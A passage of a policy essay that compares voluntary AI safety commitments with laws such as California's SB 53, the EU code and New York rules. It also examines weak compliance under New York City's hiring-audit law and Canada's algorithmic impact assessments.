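| Report on each new model | Model cards and system cards | In California, the report is due by the release date |
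| Involve outside testers | White House promises of 2023 | Signatories of the EU code normally need them, while California requires companies to disclose how far outsiders took part |
| Hold back a model that is too dangerous | Seoul promise | Part of the EU code, but not required in California unless a company's own framework includes it |
| Report serious incidents to a government | No regular practice with deadlines | Between two and 15 days under the EU code, usually 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York |
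| Report on risks from internal use | Some frameworks covered internal models | Regular confidential summaries to Californian officials |
| Protect employees who report dangers | Left to each company | California bans retaliation and requires an anonymous channel in large companies |

California's legislators openly acknowledged that their law copied an existing practice. They wrote in their findings that major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently enough. The law was meant to make the practice standard by bringing in the reluctant companies.

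The newer duties mostly give officials information that companies had little reason to volunteer, such as accident reports and assessments of unreleased models. In the United States, California did not copy the most demanding part of the Seoul promise, which was not to release a model whose risks remain intolerable, and New York dropped a similar rule.

### Does the fine reward vague promises?

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own policies gives them a reason to write vague ones, because violations are harder to prove. Suppose a company promises 30 days of outside testing before each release, then releases a model after ten. Anyone who knows the dates can show that it broke its promise. If it had promised "appropriate" testing, the attorney general would have to argue that ten days was inappropriate for that model. If the attorney general would win 80% of cases over the precise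 promise and 10% over the vague one, a $1 million fine would mean an expected loss of $800,000 with the precise wording and $100,000 with the vague wording.

Companies were already writing vague frameworks before they could be fined for violating them. Stelling and colleagues found in 2025 that most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. They add that it is still legally unclear what would count as violating a framework under SB 53. The attorney general might therefore pursue only the most obvious cases, such as a company that publishes no framework.

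The Californian fine may also be too small to have much effect in either direction. A saving of $700,000 is minor for a company with revenue of over $500 million, especially if it can release a model 20 days earlier. By contrast, the maximum European fine for a developer with revenue of $20 billion would be $600 million, which is enough to make its lawyers review a framework closely. An official finding that a company broke a commitment could cost it more in lost customers and lawsuits than the Californian fine would.

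Anthropic weakened its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The timing fits the theory that legal liability makes companies cautious about firm promises. But Anthropic gave other reasons, and several companies had weakened their commitments in 2025, before they could be fined. A better test would score the precision of the same companies' frameworks before and after January 2026, and compare the results with those for developers too small for the law's main duties.

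Legislators can limit the problem by deciding some of the content themselves. The British Treasury did this with optimistic forecasts when it published percentages that departments could use. The EU code does this in part by naming four areas of risk that every signatory must assess. California's ten topics ensure that a framework mentions outside assessment, for example, but a company could comply by saying that it uses very little. Legislators dropped requirements for specific detail and yearly audits from SB 53. Requiring specific detail would have made vague frameworks harder to write, and yearly audits would have made them easier to expose.

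### Do voluntary measures delay laws?

A company that expects a costly law has a reason to adopt voluntary measures first. Suppose an industry thinks there is a 40% chance of a law that would cost it $100 million. It would gain by spending less than $40 million on voluntary measures if they removed the threat. Modest measures might be enough, because campaigning for a law takes time and money, and campaigners may decide the remaining problem no longer justifies the effort.

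Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this idea with survey experiments on three groups that can press for environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. The experiments varied what participants learned about companies' voluntary environmental programmes, then measured how much government regulation they wanted. Each participant saw a randomly assigned description, so the differences in their answers can't be due to environmentally minded people paying more attention to such programmes.

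Relatively modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. The response of activists and officials is perhaps the most important result, because they know more about regulation than most voters and do more to get it passed.

The experiments measured what people said they wanted, not whether legislatures passed laws. They also concerned pollution, a problem with familiar legal remedies. If the effect carries over to AI, it should be weaker wherever important companies stay out of the voluntary agreement, as Microsoft and Amazon did with the White House accord of September 2026. An accident could also undo the effect by showing people that the voluntary measures did not work.

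Some evidence from AI policy supports each view. The companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 agreed to keep them until regulation took over, and more than three years later Congress had not passed a law on frontier models. Officials have presented voluntary agreements as a better alternative to regulation. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* warns that calling such measures "regulation" can weaken actual regulation, because the government may seem to have already dealt with the problem.

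In California, though, voluntary frameworks probably made a law easier to pass. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 when only a few companies had frameworks, and signed SB 53 a year later, when 12 did. By then opponents could hardly argue that a framework was impossible to write, and most of the leading companies faced little extra cost. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. But the bill was also much weaker than SB 1047, so Newsom might have signed it even without the frameworks.

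Members of Congress proposed laws despite the promises made in Washington in 2026. Five days before the September accord, senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI safety board, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). By December, members were also considering the bills to block dangerous models, and OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act even though it had signed the accord.

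The prospects for such bills improved in November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they will control from January 2027. The newsletter *Transformer* judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. But President Trump could still veto it, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, so a law would need substantial Republican support. A weak federal law could even reduce companies' existing duties if it overrode state laws in California and New York.

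So far, voluntary practices have more clearly influenced what AI laws contain than when those laws pass. Nobody can observe what Congress would have done without the promises of 2023, and Congress has passed few laws on new technology.

### The hiring law that employers could quietly ignore

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, shows that a legal duty can achieve little when outsiders can't tell who it applies to. Employers that use certain software to choose between job applicants must have an independent auditor check the software for racial and gender bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants that they use the software.

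The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the rate at which the software selects one group divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and still comply, but rejected applicants might then use it in a lawsuit.

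The employer decides whether the law applies to its software. The city's rules cover only software that must "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Suppose a recruiter gives 40% of the weight to a software score, 30% to an interview and 30% to the applicant's experience. The law covers the software because its score counts for more than any other factor. If the recruiter gives 40% to the interview and 30% to the score, the law generally does not cover the software, as long as the score doesn't overrule the other factors. Applicants see the same website and get the same rejection letter either way.

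In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

The 95% of employers with no published audit did not necessarily break the law, because they might not use such software or might use it in a way the law does not cover. The number that illegally failed to publish an audit could be anything from zero to 373. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. Perhaps most of the software was fair, but employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them. The fines, up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, gave them little reason to be careful, although each day of use can count as a separate violation.

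The city agency responsible for the law mostly waited for complaints, and received two in its first two years of enforcement. Applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know an employer is using. In December 2025 the New York state comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the agency's work. The agency had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The city's helpline also misdirected 75% of the auditors' test complaints about hiring software.

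The city could require every large employer to file a short statement on whether it uses software to rank applicants and how much weight the results carry. Outsiders would then know that an employer that filed nothing was breaking the law, and one that lied would be taking a bigger risk. SB 53 has a milder form of the same problem, because a company's revenue is often public but outsiders can only estimate how much computation it used to train a model. The law requires state officials to consider, when they review its definitions each year, whether outsiders can verify which developers it covers.

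### Canada's duty for its own departments

Since April 2020, Canada has required federal departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment for automated systems that make or help make administrative decisions, such as whether someone gets a visa or a benefit. The requirement comes from a directive of the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government spending and administration. A department must complete the assessment before it starts using the system and publish the result.

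The assessment is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risks and 41 about safeguards. The resulting score places the system at one of four levels. At level III or IV, a human must make the final decision. The score falls by 15% if the department reports at least 80% of the possible safeguards. A system with 54% of the maximum risk score would normally be at level III, which starts just above 50%, but the reduction would lower it to level II, where the software can decide alone. Because departments complete the questionnaire themselves, one that answers a little generously can avoid the requirement for a human decision.

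By April 2024, departments had published only 18 assessments, while a register compiled by Joanna Redden of Western University and her colleagues listed 303 automated tools in the federal government. Many of those tools did not need an assessment because they did not help make administrative decisions or were older than the rule. As in New York, a missing document could mean either that the duty did not apply or that someone had ignored it.

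Canada can find out why an assessment is missing more easily than New York City can. The Treasury Board knows who runs each department and can ask about a particular system, whereas the city has no list of the employers that use hiring software. In November 2025 the Canadian government published a register of more than 400 AI systems at 42 institutions. Anyone can now look for the assessment of a system on the register and, if there isn't one, ask the department why.
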